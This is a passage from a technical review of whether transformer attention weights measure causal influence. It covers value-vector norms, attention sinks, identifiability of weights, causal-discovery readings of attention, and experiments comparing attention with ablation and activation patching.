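where ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in y. Dividing by the total of all scores gives shares that add up to 1. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2, but what it extracts from the second token points in the same direction and is ten times as long. The contributions are then in the proportion 0.8 to 2. Leaving aside the residual connection, the second token gets a share of 71%, whereas a diagram of the weights would show it as the thinner line.

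The graph starts at the final vector and keeps every edge whose share exceeds a threshold. Ferrando and Voita compute the shares for each head separately, then sum them over heads, and they score the residual connection like any other incoming vector. In GPT-2, their graphs for a task that involved completing a sentence with the right name consisted largely of heads that earlier work had identified by activation patching. They also included some heads that were active for almost every prompt.

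*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) turned the method into an interactive display. It shows a map of contributions next to the ordinary attention map, because attention weights might not reflect influence properly. The contributions come from a single run with no intervention, so they measure what went into each sum but not how the output would change without it. An incoming vector that opposes the sum scores zero, so a head that suppresses something can be missing from the graph.

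*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It draws bands whose widths depend on the lengths of the vectors from attention, the feed-forward network and the residual connection. But it divides the attention band among the words by head-averaged weights, so the links between words have the same weakness as Pandey's. *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models* (Seo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) adds up attention between whole sentences, which helps with long documents but cannot show the syntax of a single sentence.

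*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) draws diagrams whose nodes are features instead of words. A feature is a direction in the model's internal state that an auxiliary network has learned and that people can often label. For a prompt beginning "The keys on the cabinet", the graph of Google's Gemma 2 contains a feature that responds to the ends of plural subjects. Each edge is the direct effect of one feature on another, and the user decides how much of the total influence to keep. The tool holds the attention weights fixed when it computes these effects, so the graph can show that information passed from one word to another, but not why a head attended to the earlier word.

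Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found that adding up the heads' contributions to an edge can hide the step that decides an answer. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. In both cases the graph had strong edges from "banana", and the features at their source didn't clearly explain why the answers differed. But different heads carried the edges, with one set active when the colour matched the fruit and another when it didn't. To test this explanation, they replaced "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads only, and the model's answer changed from yes to no. Their graphs now record each head's share of an edge.

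### From a picture to a test

Diagrams can suggest hypotheses about a head but can't test them, because the picture that suggested a hypothesis will fit it. With 144 heads and a free choice of sentences, a patient viewer will also find some head that appears to follow almost any grammatical relation. DeRose and colleagues name the selection of examples as a limitation of their tool. One response is to show many inputs at once, as *AttentionViz* (2023) does by plotting the queries and keys of many sentences in one space.

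*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool from the AI company Anthropic, gives several examples of how a small sample can mislead. Earlier work had identified a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that measures the width of a line of text. Over a broad range of text, the same head also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, and the pieces of long words. The examples suggested that it linked the tokens of all years from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

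Another head seemed to connect names of places and people, but in no obvious way. In one text, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") gave a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. Luger and colleagues guessed that the head links things that do not belong together, and wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. This also explained the link to "a", because the text was about Zambia and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia into the vector for "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08. A line that ends at a word may therefore have nothing to do with that word, which is a serious problem for comparing such lines with a parse tree.

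A successful test may support only part of a hypothesis. Brunello and colleagues asked Mistral 7B to reverse the number 13843234, and it swapped two digits. Their display showed the correct digit, an 8, in the output of a feed-forward network a few layers from the top, which suggested that the model had computed the digit but lost it in later layers. Inserting an 8 into the model's internal state corrected the swap, but the model then added an extra digit at the end, so the insertion had also disturbed something else.

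To test Pandey's first prediction, one would choose a large set of sentences like "dogs that chase cats sleep" before looking at any diagram, then count how often the subject reaches the verb in a lower layer than the neighbouring noun does. Even a clear result would only describe attention weights, and ablation would be needed to find out whether the sentence embedding depends on those links.

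## Theoretical arguments for and against treating attention as a causal graph

A transformer's computation is a causal graph by construction. Each vector is a function of vectors computed earlier, the program specifies every function, and an experimenter can overwrite any vector and rerun the computations that follow. In the full graph, a token's final vector depends on the queries, keys and values of every token it can attend to, and on the residual connections and feed-forward networks. The attention graph reduces these dependencies to one weighted edge per pair of tokens.

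The simplified graph is completely reliable about masked connections. A decoder's mask sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax in every head and layer, so later words cannot affect earlier ones, directly or indirectly. A zero weight in a single head does not rule out influence, because the word can still act through another head or a third token.

Without a mask, the softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, since exponentials are always positive. Every token in BERT is therefore connected to every other token in every head, as it would be in a network with random parameters. Because the existence of a connection gives no information about syntax, any causal or grammatical structure must lie in the sizes of the attention weights. These weights can be inaccurate measures of causal effects for several reasons.

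### The length of the value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote a head's output for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the value vector of token j after the output matrix. They proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of αf(x), not by α alone.

Suppose a head gives a comma a weight of 0.9 and a noun a weight of 0.1. If the comma's value vector has a length of 0.1 and the noun's has a length of 2, the comma contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the noun contributes 0.1 × 2 = 0.20. The noun contributes more than twice as much as the comma, even though its weight is only a ninth as large.

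Kobayashi and colleagues found a milder version of this in BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average, though in the most variable head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. Weight and length were almost uncorrelated for ordinary words (−0.06), but the correlation was −0.69 for the separator marker that BERT places after each passage, −0.34 for the start marker, and −0.25 for commas and full stops. These tokens received very large weights but generally contributed little.

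Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones (the rank correlation between rarity and vector length was 0.75), but rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). Raw weights will therefore tend to overstate how much information passes along the dependency links of the most common English words, such as "the" and "of".

The correction also helped in a German–English translation model, where contributions matched source words to their translations more accurately than weights did. However, it measures only the length of each contribution, so it does not show whether contributions cancel out or whether later layers use their direction.

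### Tokens that absorb weight

Attention sinks are tokens that attract large attention weights regardless of their meaning. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) attributes them, much as Vig did, to surplus weight that a head has to put somewhere. It adds that the first token's value vector is close to zero, so the surplus contributes little to the output. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), lists sinks in BERT, RoBERTa, large language models, multimodal models and vision transformers.

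Leaving the first token out of an analysis doesn't always remove the attention sinks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens far into the text that become sinks partway through the network. In DeepSeek-14B, some of these look like average tokens until layer 22, after which their hidden states have far larger norms than average, but their keys and values have smaller ones. Small base models have few or no secondary sinks. In the translation model NLLB-200, sinks depend on vocabulary instead of position. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) identifies them as language tags and punctuation, and recommends filtering them out before any analysis that uses attention weights.

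Sinks can still have a causal effect. Suppose the comma and the noun are the only two tokens in the example, and their value vectors are at right angles. If we set the comma's weight to zero and leave the noun's at 0.1, the head's output moves by 0.09. But if we mask the comma before the softmax, the noun's weight rises from 0.1 to 1 and its contribution from 0.20 to 2.

| | Comma | Noun |
|---|---|---|
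| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Length of value vector | 0.1 | 2 |
| Contribution | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Change in output if its weight is set to zero | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Change in output if it is masked before the softmax | 1.80 | 0.20 |

The comma contributes almost nothing itself, but its high attention score reduces the noun's contribution to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. The comma therefore ranks first by raw weight and by masking, while the noun ranks first by contribution. The size of the comma's effect depends on which intervention we mean.

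### Different weights with the same output

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) asked whether a head's output determines its attention weights. For example, if a head's value vectors have only one number each, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, then weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The second token has the largest weight in the first case and the smallest in the second. The rest of the network receives only the output, so swapping one set of weights for the other would not change the model's prediction.

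In general, for an input of n tokens and value vectors of length d, the attention weights of one token must satisfy d equations to produce a given output, plus one more because they add up to 1. That leaves at least n − d − 1 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. In BERT-base, d is 64, so such directions must exist for inputs of more than 65 tokens. Brunner and colleagues proved that for these inputs, some of the alternative weights are generally also positive, as attention weights must be.

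*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2020) proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of the attention weights that cannot affect the output. On passages of up to 128 tokens, this removed the peak in BERT's attention to the separator token in the middle layers. But effective attention weights need not add up to 1, so they can't be read as shares. In the example with three tokens, both sets of weights reduce to 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, which add up to only 0.86 and give the third token the highest score. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different projection that keeps the weights as shares.

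In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected that the proof ignores how a head computes its weights from queries and keys. Queries and keys are also short vectors, which limits the weight matrices a head can produce, so some of the alternative weights may be impossible for that head. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that weights are more identifiable than Brunner and colleagues suggested, though still not always unique for long inputs.

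Neither side's argument matters much for single sentences in BERT. Most sentences have far fewer than 64 tokens, and up to that length the attention weights are unique as long as no value vector is a combination of the others. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked this numerically in a one-layer model trained on film reviews, and it held. Non-unique weights are more of a concern for long documents. In short sentences, different weights can still produce nearly the same output, because shifting weight between two tokens with similar value vectors barely changes it.

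### Effects through queries, keys and feed-forward networks

A word also affects where attention goes. Suppose we change the vector of token j slightly, by an amount δ, before it enters a head. To a first approximation, the output for another token i changes by

αᵢⱼ · [δW + s(vⱼ − yᵢ)]

where W is the matrix that produces values, vⱼ is the value vector of token j, yᵢ is the head's output for token i before the output matrix, and s is the resulting change in the score between the two tokens. The first term is the effect through the value. The second is the effect through the key, which draws the output towards vⱼ or away from it.

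Both terms in the formula contain the attention weight, which gives some support to the causal reading. If the weight is tiny, a small change to token j has little direct effect on token i in that head. But replacing or deleting a word is a large change, which the formula does not cover. If a word with almost no weight were replaced, the new word might receive most of the weight.

The formula also excludes the effect of token i on itself, so an attention graph shows where a head attends but not why. Token i's vector supplies the query, so changing it can shift all the weights in row i, even if the token gives itself a weight close to zero. This happened when Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" and the weight on a distant "a" collapsed.

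*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) used interventions to link GPT-2's attention sink on the first token to a learned bias in the queries, the first feed-forward network's processing of the position encoding, and the matrix that produces the keys. Disrupting any one of them weakened, removed or moved the sink. None of these causes appears in an attention graph. They may also be specific to GPT-2, since other models have sinks but lack at least one of these components.

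Feed-forward networks also change the effect of what attention brings in. Suppose the comma contributes 0.09 and the noun contributes 0.20 in the same direction, and a feed-forward unit outputs only the part of their sum above 0.25. Its output is 0.04. Removing either contribution reduces the output to zero, so both have the same effect on this unit, although the noun's contribution is more than twice as large.

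These effects accumulate over layers. Brunner and colleagues used gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes in each input, to estimate how much of each input word remained in BERT's vectors. The median share of a token's own word was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the twelfth. Still, the token's own word was the largest single contributor for about 70% of tokens in the last two layers, and a trained linear transformation could identify the right word from the last layer's vectors 93% of the time. Labelling the nodes of an attention graph with words is therefore reasonable, even though most of a node's content comes from other tokens. On average, the nearest neighbours contributed more than distant words in every layer, which again makes word order hard to separate from syntax.

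### Attention as a system of structural equations

The most developed argument in favour of a causal reading comes from Rohekar and colleagues, whose graph links the words as data. They start from a linear structural equation model:

X = GX + ΛU

Here X holds the values of the variables, one per token, G holds the strength of each direct cause, and U holds the hidden factors, which the diagonal matrix Λ scales. Solving for X gives the first equation below, and the second is the output of an attention head:

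X = (I − G)⁻¹ΛU

Z = AV

Attention and a linear structural causal model both multiply a set of inputs by a matrix, so Rohekar and colleagues match the attention matrix A with (I − G)⁻¹Λ, and the values V with the hidden factors U.

The inverse (I − G)⁻¹ equals I + G + G² + …, which adds up the effects along all paths from one variable to another. An attention weight therefore corresponds to a total effect, and a large weight doesn't imply a direct link. Suppose "dogs" affects "chase" with a strength of 0.5, "chase" affects "cats" with a strength of 0.5, and there are no other links. The total effect of "dogs" on "cats" is 0.25. If we rescale the rows to add up to 1, as attention requires, we get this matrix:

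| | dogs | chase | cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| chase | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| cats | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 |

The method infers the direct links from such a matrix. It takes A from the deepest layer and computes AAᵀ, which it treats as the covariance matrix of the tokens. Dividing by the standard deviations gives correlations of 0.45 between "dogs" and "chase", 0.49 between "chase" and "cats", and 0.22 between "dogs" and "cats".

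It then tests for conditional independence using partial correlations, which measure how strongly two variables correlate when others are held constant. For "dogs" and "cats" with "chase" held constant, the partial correlation is

(ρ₁₃ − ρ₁₂ρ₂₃) / √((1 − ρ₁₂²)(1 − ρ₂₃²))

where tokens 1, 2 and 3 are the three words in order. The numerator is 0.22 − 0.45 × 0.49, or zero up to rounding. The method therefore removes the link between "dogs" and "cats", despite the attention weight of 0.14.

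A causal discovery algorithm repeats such tests for other pairs and sets of tokens, then determines the direction of as many links as it can. In this example it can't determine any, because the correlations are the same whether the causes run from left to right, from right to left, or from "chase" to both nouns. The result is a partial ancestral graph, which represents all the causal graphs consistent with the test results, including graphs with hidden common causes. Rohekar and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the true graph is one of them.

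### Results on reviews and recommendations

To explain a prediction, Rohekar and colleagues look for the smallest set of input tokens whose removal changes it. Their algorithm builds the causal graph and proposes sets of tokens connected to the prediction, starting with single tokens. It deletes each set in turn from the input and reruns the model until the prediction changes.

They tested this on a BERT model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with 25,000 reviews of each length. One baseline selected words by attention weight alone. The other also required each added word to reduce the model's preference for its original answer. The table shows the average number of tokens in an explanation.

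| Review length in tokens | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 5.5 | 8.9 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| Attention weights with a check on each word | 3.6 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Causal graph | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

In one negative review, the baselines selected "bad" along with "pizza" or "cinema", while the causal graph method selected "bad" and "but". For a model that recommends films, the graph gave smaller explanations than attention weights did in about 25% of viewing histories and larger ones in about 10%. With the graph, the film that replaced the original recommendation also tended to rank higher in the model's original top five, which suggests that the deletion disturbed the other recommendations less.

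These results show that the graph helps find inputs the model depends on. But deleting those inputs is what establishes the causal effect, and the graph is used only to choose which ones to delete. Some of the advantage over the baselines may also come from trying the smallest sets first, whereas the baselines build up one set word by word. Running the same search with a random graph would show how much the causal graph adds. Neither experiment tests the graph against known causal relations among the words or films.

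### From correlations to causes

Matching the covariances of the two systems is not in itself evidence of causation, because a linear structural equation model can reproduce any valid covariance matrix, with the variables in any order. The causal interpretation depends on assuming that a structural causal model generated each training sequence, and on the standard assumption of faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that cancel exactly.

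The covariance of the output is A·C·Aᵀ, where C is the covariance of the values. Simplifying this to AAᵀ also assumes that C is the identity matrix, so that the values of different tokens are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Rohekar and colleagues argue that C approaches the identity. Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements are hard to reconcile with this, because the tokens with the largest weights tend to have unusually short value vectors. In the example of the comma and the noun, the lengths differ by a factor of 20, so the variances would differ by a factor of about 400.

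The theorem also requires each output vector in the deepest layer to represent its own input token uniquely. This assumption fits BERT's original training, in which the model predicts hidden words from the vectors at their positions. It fits less well for a decoder, which learns to predict the next word, or for a marker token trained to represent a whole sentence.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the result is a graph of dependencies among the words. It does not show the route by which "big" reaches the final vector of "cats", because it treats all earlier layers as context. Researchers could still compare it with a dependency tree, since both have words as nodes. The example graph, dogs–chase–cats, matches the dependency tree, but linking each word to its neighbour would produce the same graph, so a real test would need longer sentences.

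Han, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *C2DLM*, cite the same link between attention and causal graphs but use it in training. They multiply attention weights by the lengths of the value vectors, because sinks distort the raw weights. They then train a language model so that the corrected weights match another model's graph of which concepts depend on which. Accuracy rose from 38.6% to 50.6% on a synthetic reasoning task, and the average gain on six other reasoning datasets was 1.31%. This suggests that making attention follow a causal graph can be useful, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces one.

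### Recovering known causes from a forecasting model

In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) simulated sets of variables that influence one another after a delay. They trained small decoders to predict the next values from the past ones, then tried to recover the causal links from the trained models. Because they had generated the data themselves, they had true graphs to compare with the recovered links.

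Their theorem uses gradients instead of attention weights. Let p be the probability that an ideal model assigns to the next value of variable i, given the past. The value of variable j from ℓ steps earlier is a direct cause exactly when

E[(∂ log p / ∂xⱼ,ₜ₋ℓ)²] > 0

The prediction must respond on average to small changes in that past value when all other past values stay the same. This identifies a cause only if causes act with a delay, the model's window includes all of them, no effects cancel exactly, and hidden variables do not create misleading associations.

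Wang and colleagues estimated this sensitivity with layer-wise relevance propagation, a gradient-based method that traces a prediction back through attention, residual connections and feed-forward networks. They kept the strongest few links for each variable and scored the resulting causal links with F1. With ten variables and linear effects, the transformer scored 0.95, slightly below the 0.98 of a specialised method for linear systems. With 100 variables and nonlinear effects, it scored only 0.58, but the next best method scored 0.18. With ten hidden variables, the transformer's score fell to 0.60, while one older method still reached 0.93.

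Wang and colleagues also tried to read the links directly from attention weights. This worked much better in one-layer models than in four-layer models, where the weights were a poor guide to the causal structure. In a single layer, each weight applies directly to one input value, whereas the upper layers of a deeper model attend to mixtures of input values. The deeper models had still learned at least as much about the causes. When Wang and colleagues used relevance propagation, these models recovered the links more accurately than one-layer models on nonlinear data and long delays.

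The theorem applies to any model that predicts well enough, although the paper's title suggests that this ability is special to transformers. A convolutional network, which has no attention, performed about as well as the deep transformer in many of the simulations. On a benchmark based on medical data, a simple two-layer network beat the transformer, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The causal information comes from accurate prediction under the right conditions, and attention is only one way to predict accurately.

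Within the model, a gradient gives the effect of a very small intervention on an input. When Wang and colleagues changed each input by one standard deviation, the effects correlated strongly with the relevance scores. For questions about causes in the outside world, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) classifies all gradient-based methods as measures of association, which can be interpreted causally only under assumptions about how the data arose.

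Those assumptions are much harder to defend for text than for the simulations. A simulated system repeats the same causal links over many thousands of time steps, whereas a sentence may occur only once. The writer's intended meaning also influences every word in the sentence, so it acts as a hidden common cause of the kind that lowered the transformer's score. Gradients from a language model can therefore indicate which earlier words its prediction is sensitive to, but they give much weaker grounds for a causal graph of the sentence.

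## Experiments that test attention against measured causal effects

Researchers can read attention weights from a model as it runs normally, but to measure a causal effect they have to intervene. Suppose a model is given "the key to the cabinets" and must predict "is" or "are", and we want to know how much the prediction depends on "key". Several interventions address this question, and they differ in what they change and what they hold fixed.

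| Intervention | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Blank out a word | "Key" becomes a token for an unknown word | The other input words |
| Replace an attention distribution | All the weights one token gives in a head | The vectors that the head mixes |
| Cut an edge | The weight that one token gives "key" | All vectors entering the layer |
| Ablate a head | The head's whole output | The layer's other heads and its residual connection |
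| Patch an activation | The vector for "key" at one layer | The vectors for all other words at that layer |
| Patch a path | That vector, as one later component receives it | The same vector, as all other components receive it |

Blanking out a word measures its total effect through every head, layer and intermediate token, while cutting an attention edge measures only the effect along one direct route. The two results can differ and both be correct, because information from "key" might reach the final vector through "cabinets".

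An experimenter can cut an edge by setting its weight to zero after the softmax and leaving the other weights alone. Attention knockout sets the score to minus infinity before the softmax, so the remaining weights grow and still sum to one. The choice matters when the weight is large. In the earlier example of a comma with a weight of 0.9, zeroing the weight moved the head's output by 0.09, and masking the score before the softmax moved it by 1.80.

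A head can also be ablated in several ways. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero, and mean ablation, which replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset. Both change the queries and keys of later layers, so later heads may attend to different words. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a way to prevent this, in which the experimenter records every attention weight in a normal run, then ablates the head in a second run that reuses those weights. Later heads then receive altered values but attend to the same words as before. Ablating with and without the recorded weights gave similar results in that study, but may not in general.

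Activation patching requires a second input that leads to a different output, such as "the keys to the cabinets". If Δ is the model's preference for "is" over "are", the effect of a patch is

(Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted)

where "clean" is the run that supplies the vector and "corrupted" is the run that receives it. Suppose Δ is 3 for the singular sentence and −2 for the plural one. Copying the vector for "key" into the plural run raises its Δ from −2 to −1, so the effect is 1/5, or 0.2. A patch that fully restored the singular preference would score 1. Path patching narrows this down to one receiving component. The banana experiment in Claude 3.5 Haiku worked this way, because it changed the colour word only in the input to certain heads.

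### Blanking out words

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and maximum-flow scores on their six-layer model, which predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with the unknown-word token and recorded how much the predicted probability of the correct answer changed. They then computed the rank correlation between these changes and the marker token's attention to each input token. The table shows the average correlation at each layer over 2,000 sentences.

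| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Maximum flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both methods clearly beat raw attention. But raw attention in the first layer, where each vector still represents a single input word, did almost as well as either method without any calculation across layers.

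The first column also shows how fragile such correlations can be. In layer one, rollout differs from raw attention only in the residual step, which raises the marker's weight on itself. This doesn't change the order of the other words, so the drop from 0.69 to 0.32 can only come from the change in the marker's own rank.

Verb number is a favourable test because it usually depends on one noun. Abnar and Zuidema also tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They used only 100 sentences and compared the attention scores with gradients rather than with the effects of blanking out words. The last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for maximum flow. On the verb task, the corresponding correlations with gradients were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61. Combining weights across layers helped a great deal in one small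 model, but made little difference in a pretrained model on a task where many words can matter.

### The dispute over "attention is not explanation"

The best-known tests of attention come from 2019 and did not use transformers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single attention layer then combines these vectors into one, which the network uses to make its prediction. They argued that if the attention weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

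The first test compared each word's attention weight with the change in the prediction when that word alone was deleted. Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that both measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. On short film reviews, τ was about 0.34, so the two measures agreed on the order of about two thirds of the pairs. Average τ ranged from 0.05 to 0.44 across all the datasets.

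Correlations with gradients were similar, at 0.08 to 0.47. They rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, so that each vector held information about only one word. This fits the high first-layer correlation in the verb model, and it suggests that much of the mismatch comes from mixing information between words before attention is applied, not from attention itself.

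In the second test, Jain and Wallace held the word vectors fixed and replaced the attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random 100 times per text, and this often changed the prediction only slightly. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01. In one negative film review, the model put most of its attention on "waste". With weights that favoured "was" instead, it predicted a negative review with the same confidence. For patients the model classified as diabetic from hospital notes, however, changing the weights did change the prediction, because a few words in those notes are decisive and nothing else in the text can replace them.

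Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, made more local changes. They set single weights in the last attention layer to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1, so that the mixture did not shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred in training. Their main models attend first to the words within each sentence and then to the sentences of a document. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had a larger effect than removing a random one. In one dataset, the model's decision changed only when the top sentence was removed in 8.7% of documents, and only when the random sentence was removed in 1.3%. Yet in all four datasets, removing the top sentence left the decision unchanged in roughly 86 to 91% of cases, even though most documents had ten sentences or fewer.

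Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention until the model's decision changed, and did the same in order of gradient. In ten of the sixteen models that mixed words before attention, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals for more than half of the texts. They concluded that attention weights are a noisy predictor of importance, a milder view than Jain and Wallace's.

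Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention weights can't be replaced at will, because the network learns to compute them together with everything else it learns. They argued that choosing new weights separately for each text gives the search for alternatives too much freedom. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens, so the search can adjust 179 weights while having to preserve only one output.

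Wiegreffe and Pinter began by checking whether the tasks needed attention at all. With all attention weights fixed at equal values and the rest of the network retrained, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another. Shuffling the weights has little effect on a model that hardly uses them, so they dropped both datasets. They also trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points. On the hospital notes of patients without diabetes, the weights already varied widely between these copies, which makes the differences that Jain and Wallace found there less striking.

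Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole second model to imitate the first model's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. The training loss was

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ·KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷₐ and ŷ_b are the two models' predictions and αₐ and α_b are their attention weights. The first term is the distance between the predictions, the second is the divergence between the weights, and λ sets the balance. Such models existed for all four remaining datasets and were about as accurate as the originals, though their weights were less extreme than those from the text-by-text search.

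Finally, they gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes every word separately, without context. The table shows the network's F1 for each set.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
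| Imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself. The imitating model's weights were much worse than the original ones on every task except anaemia, and on film reviews they were worse than equal weights. So the original weights carry information about which words matter.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the weak correlations and confirm that models with the same predictions and different weights exist, but they reject the conclusion that learned weights are arbitrary. I think both sides are right, because they were testing different things. If several sets of weights lead to the same prediction, we can't infer that the model needed the words it attended to. The original weights, acting on the original vectors, could still have produced the prediction. A causal account of one run doesn't have to be unique,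 unlike the kind of explanation that *Attention is not Explanation* requires.

### Attention and patching in a small transformer

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) compares attention with activation patching in a two-layer encoder of about 500,000 parameters. The model classifies elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ + ax + b, by their rank. The rank is the number of independent rational solutions of infinite order, and here it is always 0 or 1. The input is a sequence of 128 numbers, and the number at a prime position p comes from counting the curve's solutions modulo p. A marker token at the front collects the information for the prediction, much like BERT's [CLS] token. Accuracy is above 99% for both ranks.

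For 200 pairs of curves, Konda copied the vector at one position from the model's run on a rank-0 curve into its run on a rank-1 curve and measured how much the model's preference changed. The table shows the marker token's attention weights in one of the first layer's four heads.

| Position | Patching effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
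| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 has the largest patching effect but receives almost no attention, while position 11 receives the most attention but has hardly any effect. Attention still matches the broad pattern of the effects, since the marker attends much more to prime positions than to others, and seven of the ten positions with the largest effects are prime. This makes mathematical sense because the numbers at prime positions determine all the rest.

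The mismatch is strong evidence against ranking individual inputs by their attention weights, but weaker evidence that the direct routes are inactive. Position 31 could get more weight in the other three heads, although Konda reports that 11 and 13 are the most attended primes across all layers. Even the largest effect is only 3.4% of the full difference between the two runs. A patching effect also depends on how much the two curves differ at a position, whereas an attention weight comes from a single curve. Position 31 may also influence the marker through other positions, which its direct weight would not show.

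### Moving attention and checking behaviour

If attention weight caused a model to use a word better, then giving the word more weight should change the model's behavior. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested this in the decoders GPT-2, OPT-1.3B, and the 1B and 3B versions of LLaMA-3.2. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks relay context along a sentence. To strengthen this effect, they added a constant δ to the attention scores of all such tokens before the softmax, in every head and layer.

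With δ = 2, the average weight on these tokens rose 16% in OPT, from 0.0113 to 0.0131, and 24% in the smaller LLaMA, from 0.0112 to 0.0139. The researchers then measured how well the models used context at different distances.

| Model | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No significant change |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion parameters | No significant change |
| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion parameters | Up to 5.0 percentage points worse |
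| OPT-1.3B | 2.8 points better at a distance of 15 tokens, 1.5 points worse at 40, about zero overall |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a computation without controlling it, but their null results justify less confidence than that conclusion suggests. Their only check that the weights had moved was at a distance of five tokens, while the important null results concern distances of 40 to 90. The result for the larger LLaMA rests on two random seeds. The measured 24% rise in these tokens' share of attention is also oddly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so in a single head the share should rise by more than 24% unless it was already over three quarters. They also added the same constant in every head, so helpful and harmful changes could have cancelled out.

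A companion experiment supports the same conclusion more convincingly. Adding a comma at likely clause boundaries in the last 80 tokens lowered GPT-2's probability for a target word by 0.007, while adding random words in random places lowered it by 0.029. A new comma gets its own vector in every layer and can collect information there, whereas extra attention to an existing comma only gives more weight to what its vector already contains. But the two conditions differed in both the token added and its position, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the comma.

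Dangal and Shakya's last piece of evidence is harder to accept. They gave the models four facts about invented names and counted how often the right name ranked above the other three. When the relevant fact was 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials and the smaller LLaMA in 58.5%. They say this contradicts what attention would predict, but attention falls off more steeply with distance in LLaMA, so the prediction would be that LLaMA does worse. Both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, which does count against attention, though the spacing between the facts also changed.

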